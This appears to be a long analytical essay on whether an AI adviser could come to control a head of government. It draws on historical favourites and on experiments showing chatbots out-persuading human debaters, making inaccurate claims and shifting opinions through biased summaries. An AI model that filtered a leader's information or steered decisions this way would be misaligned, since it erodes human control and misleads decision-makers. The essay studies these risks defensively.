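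On the day the Axios report appeared, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explains that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He opposed AI government even if it would be more efficient, and compared the question to old arguments for autocracy. He thought automating some of these tasks could save lives, but wanted limits in other areas, such as AI systems that develop their successors without adequate human supervision.

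He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its original report.

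Outside observers were divided. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the report was unfair to Anthropic, since people already let AI make some decisions whenever they use it to write software. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements, but argued that most AI companies had no good alternative to an eventual handover. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supported a handover, and thought other Anthropic leaders had been more explicit.

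The comparison with self-driving cars works less well for heads of government. Engineers can count crashes over millions of miles and compare them with human drivers' record, but decisions about war are too rare and too different from one another to produce comparable statistics. Even if an AI were better than any president at judging a rival's intentions, there might be no way to prove it.

An AI adviser to a president doesn't fit well into either of Amodei's categories. It does not govern, because the president keeps the legal authority, and it does not complete the task, because she gives the order. Her signature would satisfy a rule that humans must stay in control even if the AI in effect made most of her decisions, as the busy minister's adviser does in Aghion and Tirole's model. A government could reach that position without anyone proposing a handover.

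## Court favourites and chief ministers who came to control rulers

Many monarchs kept the sole legal right to decide while someone close to them made most of the decisions. Historians have studied how these favourites and ministers gained influence, what it depended on and how they lost it. Their cases help to show whether an adviser can control a ruler through advice alone, since most favourites also had other kinds of power.

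### Sejanus and Tiberius

In AD 14, the year he became emperor of Rome, Tiberius made Lucius Aelius Sejanus joint commander of the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard. Within about a year Sejanus was sole commander. By AD 23, the city's leading men were reportedly visiting him at dawn to ask him to pass requests on to the emperor.

Tacitus, in *The Annals*, explains what Sejanus hoped to gain by persuading the ageing emperor Tiberius to leave Rome. Sejanus would control who saw him and would handle most of his letters, because soldiers carried them. He also expected Tiberius to hand over more of the work in retirement. Tiberius left in AD 26 and never returned. On the journey south, rocks fell on a dinner party in a seaside cave, and rescuers found Sejanus on his hands and knees, shielding the emperor. After that Tiberius trusted him completely. The emperor settled on Capri the following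 year.

Champlin points out in *Seianus Augustus* (2012) that Sejanus held no official power until he became consul in AD 31, the last year of his life. He commanded about 10,000 guardsmen, the only significant military force in Italy, but they hardly appear in the accounts of his rise. Champlin traces his power to his closeness to Tiberius and control of access to him. People said that nobody could become consul without Sejanus's help.

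According to Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, an officer called Macro arrived in Rome on 18 October AD 31 with a letter from Tiberius, and told Sejanus privately that it would grant him greater powers. Sejanus hurried into the Senate. Macro then promised the guards outside a reward from Tiberius, sent them back to their camp and posted the night watch in their place. Dio says the long letter mixed other business with mild complaints about Sejanus and ended by ordering that he be kept under guard. The senators condemned him to death that same day. According to Dio, Tiberius had been so unsure of the outcome that he had ships ready for his own escape.

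The historian Josephus, writing about sixty years later, says Tiberius turned against Sejanus after Antonia, Tiberius's sister-in-law, sent a trusted slave to Capri with a letter of warning. If that is true, a single letter that bypassed Sejanus may have been enough to bring him down. But the ancient writers knew how the story ended, and Champlin thinks this thoroughly distorted their accounts. Tacitus wrote more than eighty years after Tiberius left Rome and could only guess at what Sejanus had been thinking.

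### The Frankish mayors of the palace

The mayor of the palace managed the household of the Merovingian kings, who ruled much of what is now France, Belgium and western Germany. After King Dagobert I died in 639, several of his successors came to the throne as children, and mayors governed for them. One family, later known as the Carolingians, gradually gained control of the office. In 687 Pippin of Herstal, the mayor of the eastern kingdom, defeated the western kingdom's army at Tertry. His son Charles Martel governed without a king for the last four years of his life. In 743 Charles's sons put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne. One of the sons, also called Pippin, deposed Childeric in 751 and became king.

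Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's son Charlemagne, wrote the best-known description of the last Merovingians. He describes a long-haired, bearded king who sat on his throne and gave ambassadors the answers that others had taught him. But Einhard served the family that had taken the throne. In *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*, McKitterick (2000) argues that historians were wrong to treat him as a reliable political commentator, and has similar doubts about the eighth-century annals on which later accounts depend. She quotes the sixteenth-century lawyer François Hotman, who suspected that Pippin and his sons had found "men of ingenuity" to exaggerate the old kings' laziness.

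Other evidence suggests that the kings were less helpless than Einhard claimed. Childebert III, who reigned from 694 to 711, gave legal judgments against the mayor's own family. Palmer (2025), in *'Do-Nothing Kings'*, connects the dynasty's poor reputation with its attention to administration rather than war. Fouracre, in *Comparing the resources of the Merovingian and Carolingian states*, finds it hard to demonstrate the common assumption that the Carolingians had greater resources. The mayors' control over the kings before Pippin took the throne was probably less complete than his family's writers claimed.

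### Wei Zhongxian and the Ming emperor's paperwork

In Ming China, officials governed largely by sending written reports to the palace. The grand secretaries, the emperor's senior civilian advisers, drafted a reply to each report and attached it on a slip of paper. The emperor approved or changed the draft in red ink. One man could not answer so many reports, so emperors let palace eunuchs write many of the red-ink replies. A eunuch who supervised this work could influence what the emperor read and what went out in his name.

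Wei Zhongxian came to control the Tianqi Emperor even though he reportedly could not read. His ally was Madame Ke, the emperor's former wet nurse. The emperor, who came to the throne in 1620 aged fourteen, loved carpentry. In a well-known story, Wei would bring him state papers when he was busy at his workbench, and the emperor would tell Wei to deal with them himself.

In 1623 Wei also took charge of the Eastern Depot, the palace's secret police. The next year the official Yang Lian accused him of twenty-four crimes. Wei kept the emperor's support, and in 1625 Yang and several other critics died in prison after torture. Wei's supporters took over many government posts, and governors built temples in his honour while he was still alive.

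When the emperor died in 1627, his younger brother succeeded him and owed Wei nothing. Within three months the new emperor had banished Wei, who hanged himself on the journey. Most of what we know comes from scholar-officials, whom Wei had persecuted and who had reason to make him look wicked and the late emperor foolish. There is much better evidence for the deaths and the temples than for the story about the workbench.

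### Olivares and Philip IV

The Count-Duke of Olivares joined the household of the future Philip IV of Spain in 1615. Philip became king six years later, aged fifteen, and Olivares soon held court posts that put him in the king's bedchamber in the morning and beside him when he rode out. Many of his opponents sat on the royal councils, so he moved important business to small committees whose members he chose.

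Yet Olivares complained that King Philip neglected government and urged him to study his state papers, and in time Philip read them fairly diligently. Their long partnership suggests that a minister can dominate policy even when the ruler is reasonably well informed, perhaps because the ruler agrees with him.

In 1640 Catalonia and Portugal rebelled, partly because Olivares had pressed them for more money and soldiers. The war went badly, and many nobles stayed away from court in protest. In January 1643 Philip dismissed him after nearly twenty-two years. Olivares left Madrid without resisting and died in exile from the court two years later.

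### Rasputin and the last tsar

Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian peasant with a reputation as a holy man, met Tsar Nicholas II and his wife Alexandra in 1905. Their only son had haemophilia, a disorder in which a small injury can cause dangerous bleeding, and Alexandra came to believe that Rasputin's prayers kept the boy alive.

Rasputin's political influence was greatest after Nicholas left the capital in 1915 to command the army. Alexandra wrote to Nicholas constantly and passed on Rasputin's opinions, especially about whom to appoint. In the eighteen months after Nicholas left, Russia had four prime ministers. A group of aristocrats and a right-wing politician murdered Rasputin in December 1916, hoping to save the monarchy, but it fell less than three months later.

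Historians disagree about how much Rasputin changed Tsar Nicholas II's decisions. In 1914 he warned Nicholas against going to war, and Nicholas went to war anyway. In September 1916 Nicholas told his wife, Alexandra, that Rasputin's views of people were sometimes strange and that they should be careful about senior appointments. That month, he made Rasputin's candidate, Alexander Protopopov, head of the interior ministry. But Protopopov was also a senior member of parliament whom others had recommended. Alexandra had strong opinions, and Rasputin may often have approved people she already favoured. Newspapers and political enemies had good reason to exaggerate his role.

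Exaggerated accounts of Rasputin's influence may also have increased it. People who believed that he could make or ruin a career brought him petitions, and some officials granted the favours he requested in scribbled notes. The officials could not easily find out whether the tsar listened to him, and refusing might have been risky.

### How favourites gained control

In all five cases, the favourite's influence grew most when the ruler was very young or far away. Tiberius was on Capri and Nicholas was at army headquarters. The Tianqi Emperor, Philip IV and several of the Merovingians came to the throne as boys. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser decides more often when the ruler is less likely to learn the facts, and distance, youth and fatigue all make the facts harder to learn.

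Control of access and control of information usually went together. A senator who could not see Tiberius could write to him, but Sejanus's soldiers carried the letters. Wei's position was even stronger in one respect, because he influenced both the reports the emperor received and the replies sent in his name. An official's objection to a decision might never reach the emperor, and the official might not find out.

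Rulers could protect themselves by asking others for advice, so favourites had good reason to put allies in important posts and drive out rivals. Once Wei's supporters held enough of these posts, a second opinion was likely to match his. Tacitus blames Sejanus for destroying several of Tiberius's relatives, the people best placed to reach the emperor without Sejanus's help. Modern historians doubt that Sejanus was behind as many prosecutions as Tacitus suggests.

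### Power from advice alone

A purely advisory AI cannot command guards, arrest critics or hand out jobs, so these cases are useful comparisons only to the extent that the favourite's power came from advice. The mayors of the palace are a poor comparison because they had great estates and led armies, and after Tertry a king who rejected their advice could have done little to stop them. Wei's last four years are not much better, because by then he ran the secret police.

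Sejanus and Olivares had some power of their own, since both gave out posts and Sejanus commanded the Praetorian Guard. But each fell as soon as the ruler openly withdrew his support, so most of their power probably depended on that support. Tiberius removed Sejanus with a letter to the Senate, which would have been much harder to do to a mayor of the palace with his own army.

Wei had the emperor's confidence before he ran the secret police, and Olivares was close to Philip before he chose the members of any committee. An adviser with no means of acting may therefore acquire some by persuading the ruler to grant them. Even if we exclude what Wei did as head of the secret police, we still have to explain how he got the job.

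Rasputin comes closest to holding power through advice alone. He had no government office or soldiers, so he could influence policy only if somebody listened to him. However, historians are less sure how much influence he had than they are in the other cases.

A clearer example of filtering comes from the United States, where a stroke partly paralysed President Woodrow Wilson in October 1919. For months his wife, Edith, and his doctor kept most visitors away. Edith Wilson, who had no official position, said in her memoirs that she made no decisions about public affairs but did decide which matters were important enough to show her husband, and when. In November the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which Wilson had negotiated. His former confidant Edward House wrote to suggest a compromise and got no answer. The Senate rejected the treaty again in March 1920.

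House's plan might have failed even if Wilson had read it, because Wilson had opposed major concessions before his stroke. But whoever decides what an isolated leader reads can have considerable latent power, even without troops, patronage or any wish to rule.

### Rulers who took power back

Philip IV dismissed Olivares without a trial or a battle, and Wilhelm II removed Otto von Bismarck almost as easily. Bismarck had led the Prussian government since 1862 and had done more than anyone to unite Germany, but he could not keep control of access to the monarch once Wilhelm objected. In 1890 he tried to enforce an 1852 order requiring Prussian ministers to consult him before taking business to the king. Wilhelm, who was 31 and already disagreed with him about how to treat workers and socialists, demanded that Bismarck cancel the order. Bismarck refused and resigned that March.

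Louis XIV of France avoided the problem for much longer. When his chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, died in 1661, the 22-year-old king announced that he would not appoint another. He forbade his officials to sign anything without his orders, and kept his mother and the great nobles out of his inner council. He divided business among several ministers who depended on his favour and often competed with one another. They still influenced him a great deal, but none of them controlled everything he heard. He kept this arrangement until his death in 1715.

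The system Louis chose fits a broader pattern that Jost (2025) describes in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, in which officials' influence is shaped by how centralised decision-making is and what leaders look for when they select people. Modern leaders have much the same problem as Louis did. They need the expertise of foreign policy professionals, who may obstruct them or prove disloyal, as Tallo (2025) explains in *Organizing Mistrust*.

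These cases are good evidence that a ruler can get rid of an adviser whose power depends on the ruler, but they also show that this can take a long time. Olivares had been in power for almost twenty-two years and Bismarck for more than twenty-seven when they were dismissed, and Spain never recovered Portugal. Removing a favourite also did not always make the ruler independent. Philip said he would govern by himself, but he soon relied heavily on Olivares's nephew, Luis de Haro.

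Rulers did not always make better decisions once they were free of a strong adviser, who may be the only person stopping them from doing something foolish. Within months of Bismarck's departure, Germany let a secret treaty with Russia lapse, which many historians regard as a mistake.

### Advisers whom the chronicles leave out

A collection of famous favourites cannot show how often advisers come to control rulers. Chroniclers wrote about Sejanus because his rise and fall were extraordinary, and they had much less reason to record a secretary who advised an emperor for twenty years and changed almost nothing.

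Chroniclers were probably more likely to describe court advisers who gained control over a ruler than those who did not, which would make such control look more common than it was. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 advisers gained control, and that chroniclers described all 20 but only 10 of the rest. Two-thirds of the advisers in the chronicles would have controlled a ruler, although the true share was 2 per cent.

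Politics distorted the record as well. Criticising a king could be treason, so his subjects often blamed his advisers instead, and kings sometimes found this convenient. Philip's share of the responsibility for Spain's defeats was easier to overlook once Olivares had gone. These old cases can show how an adviser might gain control, but estimating advisers' usual influence requires records of ordinary meetings.

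### American presidents' advisers, 1947 to 1988

The political scientists Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub collected such records for *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023). The records are notes and transcripts of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers, from Harry Truman's presidency to Ronald Reagan's. Only 791 were formal meetings of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy. The researchers divided the records into 104,504 speaking turns by 1,134 people.

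The researchers wanted to know whether presidents with more hawkish advisers, meaning those readier to favour force, made more aggressive decisions. They estimated hawkishness from advisers' biographies, because judging advisers by what they recommended in the meetings would have been circular. The estimates drew on Cold War surveys in which American foreign policy officials and experts had answered fifteen questions about the use of force. The researchers fitted a statistical model of how the answers varied with details such as birth decade, education, party, and military or diplomatic experience, then applied it to everyone in the meetings.

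Presidents used the meetings to seek advice, not just to announce what they had already decided. In a random sample of 258, they asked for information, ideas or recommendations in about a third of their speaking turns, and 64 per cent of the meetings included some disagreement. In another sample, participants at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend force or confrontation than those at the 20th.

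Advisers also differed in what they emphasised. The most hawkish speaker in an administration used a smaller share of words connected with diplomacy than the least hawkish, and the gap was about 73 per cent of the average share. This is a mild form of filtering, because two honest advisers can give a president quite different pictures of the same crisis.

Of the 950 decisions about adversaries in the main test, 702 were conflictual, ranging from verbal threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. The researchers averaged the advisers' hawkishness in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more. Moving from the least to the most hawkish group of advisers more than tripled the expected number of conflictual decisions, with other measured factors held constant.

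That comparison is between extremes, and replacing one adviser would usually matter far less. Effects multiply in the statistical model, so if moving across the full range triples the expected number of conflictual decisions, moving a tenth of the range raises it by about 12 per cent. The starting point is also low, at roughly one conflictual decision about an adversary for every four meetings.

The president's own estimated hawkishness had no consistent relationship with the decisions. But this result is based on only eight presidents, so one unusual president could have affected it a great deal.

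Presidents choose their advisers, so hawkish advice might reflect what the president already wanted. Jost and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing meetings within the same administration and accounting for the subjects discussed, the number of recent military disputes and the departments represented. Differences between administrations accounted for only about 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in hawkishness, so presidents did not simply surround themselves with people who thought alike. Malis (2024) found that leaders from dovish parties were more than twice as likely as leaders from hawkish ones to appoint independents or members of another party.

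In a separate check, the researchers ignored the meetings and looked at who the senior advisers were each month. More hawkish teams were again associated with more American involvement in military disputes. But presidents did not choose their advisers at random, and statistical controls cannot fully replace an experiment. The records are also incomplete, because some remain classified and historians chose which of the rest to publish. Advisers may have had more or less influence in the missing meetings.

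Jost and colleagues found no significant difference in their records between advisers' influence on experienced leaders and on inexperienced ones. *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders, 2017), a study of how the balance of experience between leaders and advisers affects foreign policy decisions, suggests that advisers may have less sway over experienced leaders. Jost and colleagues also found that adviser hawkishness mattered both during and outside international crises, so its effect does not come only from routine business.

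Later work from the project examined which advisers have more influence. In a 2023 talk, *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Schub reported that hawks had more influence, as did advisers who prepared more before meetings, though these were generally different people. Advisers with more experience or better social connections did not have more influence. By 2026, when Kertzer gave the talk *Advisers in Foreign Policy* at MIT, the project had nearly 700,000 pages of records, and hawks still appeared to have an advantage.

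These advisers also had some power outside the meetings. Secretaries of state and defence run large departments, and they can resign or leak to the press if they are angry. *The Role of Advisors* (2025), by the same four researchers, lists counsel, agenda control and political pressure as ways advisers affect decisions. The meeting study also cannot distinguish between changing a president's mind and supplying a view on an issue the president had not considered. The researchers do not expect their results to apply equally under dictators who punish advisers for disagreeing. But the study is much better evidence of advisers' ordinary influence than the story of any favourite, because it includes the meetings in which presidents did nothing.

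### Where an AI adviser differs

An AI model has no family to put on the throne and no faction demanding posts, so it lacks some of the motives that drove the mayors of the palace. A leader can also stop consulting it without preparing to flee, whereas Tiberius kept ships ready for his escape when he moved against Sejanus. But courtiers knew who Olivares's relatives and enemies were and could take that into account when they heard his advice, while a model's leanings are harder to see.

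A favourite also had to spend years placing allies around the ruler, while thousands of officials may already use the same model as the president. But their shared use of it makes a consistent bias easier to discover, because they can compare the answers they get. Tiberius, living on Capri, had little to compare with what Sejanus told him.

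## Experiments on AI persuasion with members of the public

Unlike records of presidents' meetings, experiments can separate an adviser's influence from what the listener already wanted, because researchers randomly assign listeners to advisers. Several teams have run such experiments with AI models and tens of thousands of ordinary people.

In the usual design, participants rate their agreement with a statement about policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchange typed messages with an AI model instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated, such as travel. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. The control group matters because people often give a different answer the second time, even if nobody has tried to change their minds.

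Suppose a control group and a group that hears the AI's case both start with an average rating of 40. Afterwards the control group still averages 40, while the second group averages 50. The persuasion effect is 10 points. Everyone in the second group may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them may have moved by 50 and the rest not at all, so a 10-point effect does not mean that one person in ten switched sides.

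Dahl measures power by a similar subtraction, taking how likely a person is to do something under another's influence and subtracting how likely they would be to do it anyway. The control group provides the second number, which was missing when Trump consulted Grok. But these experiments mostly measure what people say they think, rather than what they do, as Dahl's measure requires. Whether a ten-point shift in opinion changes a decision depends on the person's initial view. If the president mobilises once she thinks an attack is at least 50 per cent likely, a ten-point increase would be enough from 45 per cent but not from 20.

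### AI models against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who were unusually good at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

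One group of human persuaders, the selected laypeople, consisted of roughly the top tenth of 1,154 competitors in a persuasion tournament. Another group was made up of 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters also had a good deal of help, since they chose which policy positions everyone would argue for, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

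| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasion effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with AI's result in the same experiment, while the other rows use AI's average across all three experiments. In same-experiment comparisons, AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 points afterwards.

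The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. Debaters could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but they became only about one point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

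AI was also better at changing the minds of people who disagreed. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children. Donating was a real action, but it cost them £1 at most. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, a talk with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a talk with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

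### Many claims, delivered quickly

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI models produced 294 words in less than a second. To test whether length and speed explained the models' lead over the coached debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about as long as the debaters took before sending them. The models' persuasion effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, and their lead disappeared.

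This gives some support to the idea behind low-bandwidth oracles, since shorter answers made the AI less persuasive. But the limit removed less than a third of the effect. An AI adviser allowed only fifty words at a time might still be about as persuasive to a government as a champion debater.

The slower models also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated these models' arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell only about half as much. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion. After allowing for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI.

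That is good evidence that the volume of information matters, but it does not explain why. Each extra claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Speed itself could also matter, because a reader who gets a long reply at once has less time to think of objections. A president given 37 claims in 14 minutes would have about 23 seconds to consider each one, which is not enough time to look any of them up.

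Telling a chatbot to use facts and evidence does not always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) told some chatbots simply to persuade and others to persuade with facts and evidence. Three of the four models in their first experiment were slightly more persuasive with the second instruction. The fourth, GPT-4.1, raised the share of people on its side by 17 percentage points with the first instruction but only 13 with the second. The effect of an instruction therefore has to be tested on the model a government uses.

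### How training for persuasion affects accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in late 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the largest study so far. It examined what makes a language model more persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 people in the UK each talk to one of 19 models, covering 707 political issues in total, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

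Models that knew a participant's starting opinion, or details such as age and party, were on average only about 0.4 points more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Instructions and later training had the largest effects. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could, and later training raised persuasion by as much as 51 per cent.

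The most successful training method used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to recognize which replies tended to change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the open models' original effect of 7.3. With this method, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

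The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81 per cent of their claims were rated as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and a smaller share of its claims were accurate. A ministry that paid for access to GPT-4o could have received the more persuasive but less accurate version under the same product name.

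The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The combination would persuade people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at first. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in an average condition.

When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so false claims do not seem to explain why these models were persuasive. The models more likely lost accuracy because they had to produce many supporting facts and started to run out of true ones. This loss is probably avoidable, since some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders.

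Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at spotting the errors. Whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no relationship with the share of that partner's claims that were false. Fact-checking would not protect them from the filtering described earlier either. David Rand, a senior author of the *Science* paper, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments made entirely of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

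### Voters and well-known candidates

People with firm opinions are harder to persuade. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. A chatbot that agreed with the voter had little effect.

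The team also ran experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and one on a ballot measure in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts effects were above ten points, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Most Americans had spent years forming a view of Trump, but probably knew much less about the ballot measure. A head of government may likewise be hard to move on a rival she has dealt with for a decade and much easier to move on an unfamiliar mineral dispute. (In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.)

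Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects did not depend on hiding that aim. The chatbots had instructions to be truthful but still made false claims, some more than others. If a model has better information about one side of a dispute than the other, it could mislead a leader in one direction even if everyone involved wanted it to be honest.

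An effect of four points is small compared with the effects on less familiar issues, but it may be large for politics. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a campaign video on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. The chatbots had some advantage, because the video lasted at most a minute and the conversations typically ran to seven exchanges.

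A leader doesn't have to chat with a model to be influenced by it. In the *Science* study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, about two-thirds as much as a conversation. Much of the effect would therefore probably remain if a leader only read the model's answer on a printout from an aide.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change fades within a month. A month after the first *Science* experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. About a third of the effect on American voters also lasted a month, according to Vargiu and Nai.

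In the longest follow-up, 2,782 participants from the 2026 experiments rated the same policy positions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. There was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children.

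How much this matters for a leader depends on when she has to decide. A president who orders a mobilisation the same evening acts while the effect is strongest, and she cannot undo the order by later returning to her old opinion. A policy that takes a year to prepare gives the effect time to fade, unless she keeps consulting the model. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect or only renew it.

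### Influence that nobody intended

All the chatbots described so far had instructions to persuade. A minister who asks for background information has not asked to be persuaded, and the developer may not want to influence her either. Two experiments tested what happens when a chatbot has no instructions to persuade.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia summaries, and others read summaries that GPT-4o had written as a historian and teacher, without being asked to favour either side. Both sets of summaries were factually accurate. Readers then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate,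 and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

People who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries scored 3.57 on average, and those who read Wikipedia scored 3.47. The difference would be 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers told GPT-4o to write from a liberal point of view, the difference from Wikipedia roughly doubled.

The effect is small, and it was not clear when the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Wikipedia may have its own slant, so the experiment shows that the two sources differ, not which one is neutral. Even so, an accurate summary that nobody meant to be persuasive had a measurable effect. Daniel Karell, the senior author, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects "could compound" for someone who often uses chatbots to look up facts, and ministers receive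 background summaries almost every day.

Unintended influence can also be good for people. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared such influence with the results of deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue and questions experts who disagree. Citizens often change their minds during these events, in a way many people consider fair. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans to discuss some of the 65 proposals from these polls with one of six models, which had no instructions to persuade.

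About 44 per cent of the participants said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. The control group, which talked about travel, showed no such pattern. This suggests that the models were passing on some of the same considerations people hear in a well-run discussion. But people may have reached similar results in different ways, and about half of the proposals were about chatbots themselves rather than ordinary politics.

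The AI conversations also lacked one benefit of the deliberative polls, which had brought citizens' opinions closer together. After the AI conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out than before, though not clearly more so than in the control group. People in a deliberative poll have to listen to neighbours who disagree with them, whereas a president or anyone else alone with a chatbot can steer the conversation towards what they already think.

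### Warnings

If people trust AI advice because they think it is neutral, telling them that it may be biased should weaken its effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. The study instructed GPT-4.1 to talk them out of the belief while remaining truthful.

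Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the political party they opposed. The strongest version, which added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced the change in belief by 28 per cent. A milder version reduced it by 23 per cent. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. They also became less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information on policy.

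A warning that mentions no party may work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning reduced the change in attitudes by about 48 per cent, without significantly reducing general trust in AI. Some participants also learned which position the chatbot would argue for, but this gave them no detectable extra protection.

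Crawford and Sobel's finance minister interprets her adviser's messages in light of what she knows about its bias, but real people seem to become more cautious in general. This caution is useful against a manipulative adviser but harmful when the adviser is right. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warning made people less likely to accept corrections that most economists would have wanted them to accept.

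The effect of warnings also seems to depend on how the AI influences people. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI suggested how to complete their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' opinions moved towards it. Most did not notice the bias or the change in their views. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people before and after the task and that "nothing helped". People can argue with a chatbot that makes a case, but they may make a suggested phrase part of their own argument before thinking about it. Officials who use AI to draft memos may therefore need a different safeguard from those who ask it for advice.

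### Differences between a survey and a cabinet room

The participants were paid volunteers. Most voters would not choose to discuss policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes, so the results are a poor guide to how chatbots affect elections. This objection applies less to leaders, because a president with a decision to make has a strong reason to read the answer carefully and ask for more.

The president also has a stronger reason to be sceptical than the participants did. They could change their opinion about a policy without any consequences, and the most they could lose in the donation experiment was £1. Someone who expects to answer for thousands of deaths may demand better evidence, or hold on to her first opinion more stubbornly. A change of opinion also doesn't necessarily lead to an order. The president might become ten points more worried about an attack and still wait for her generals.

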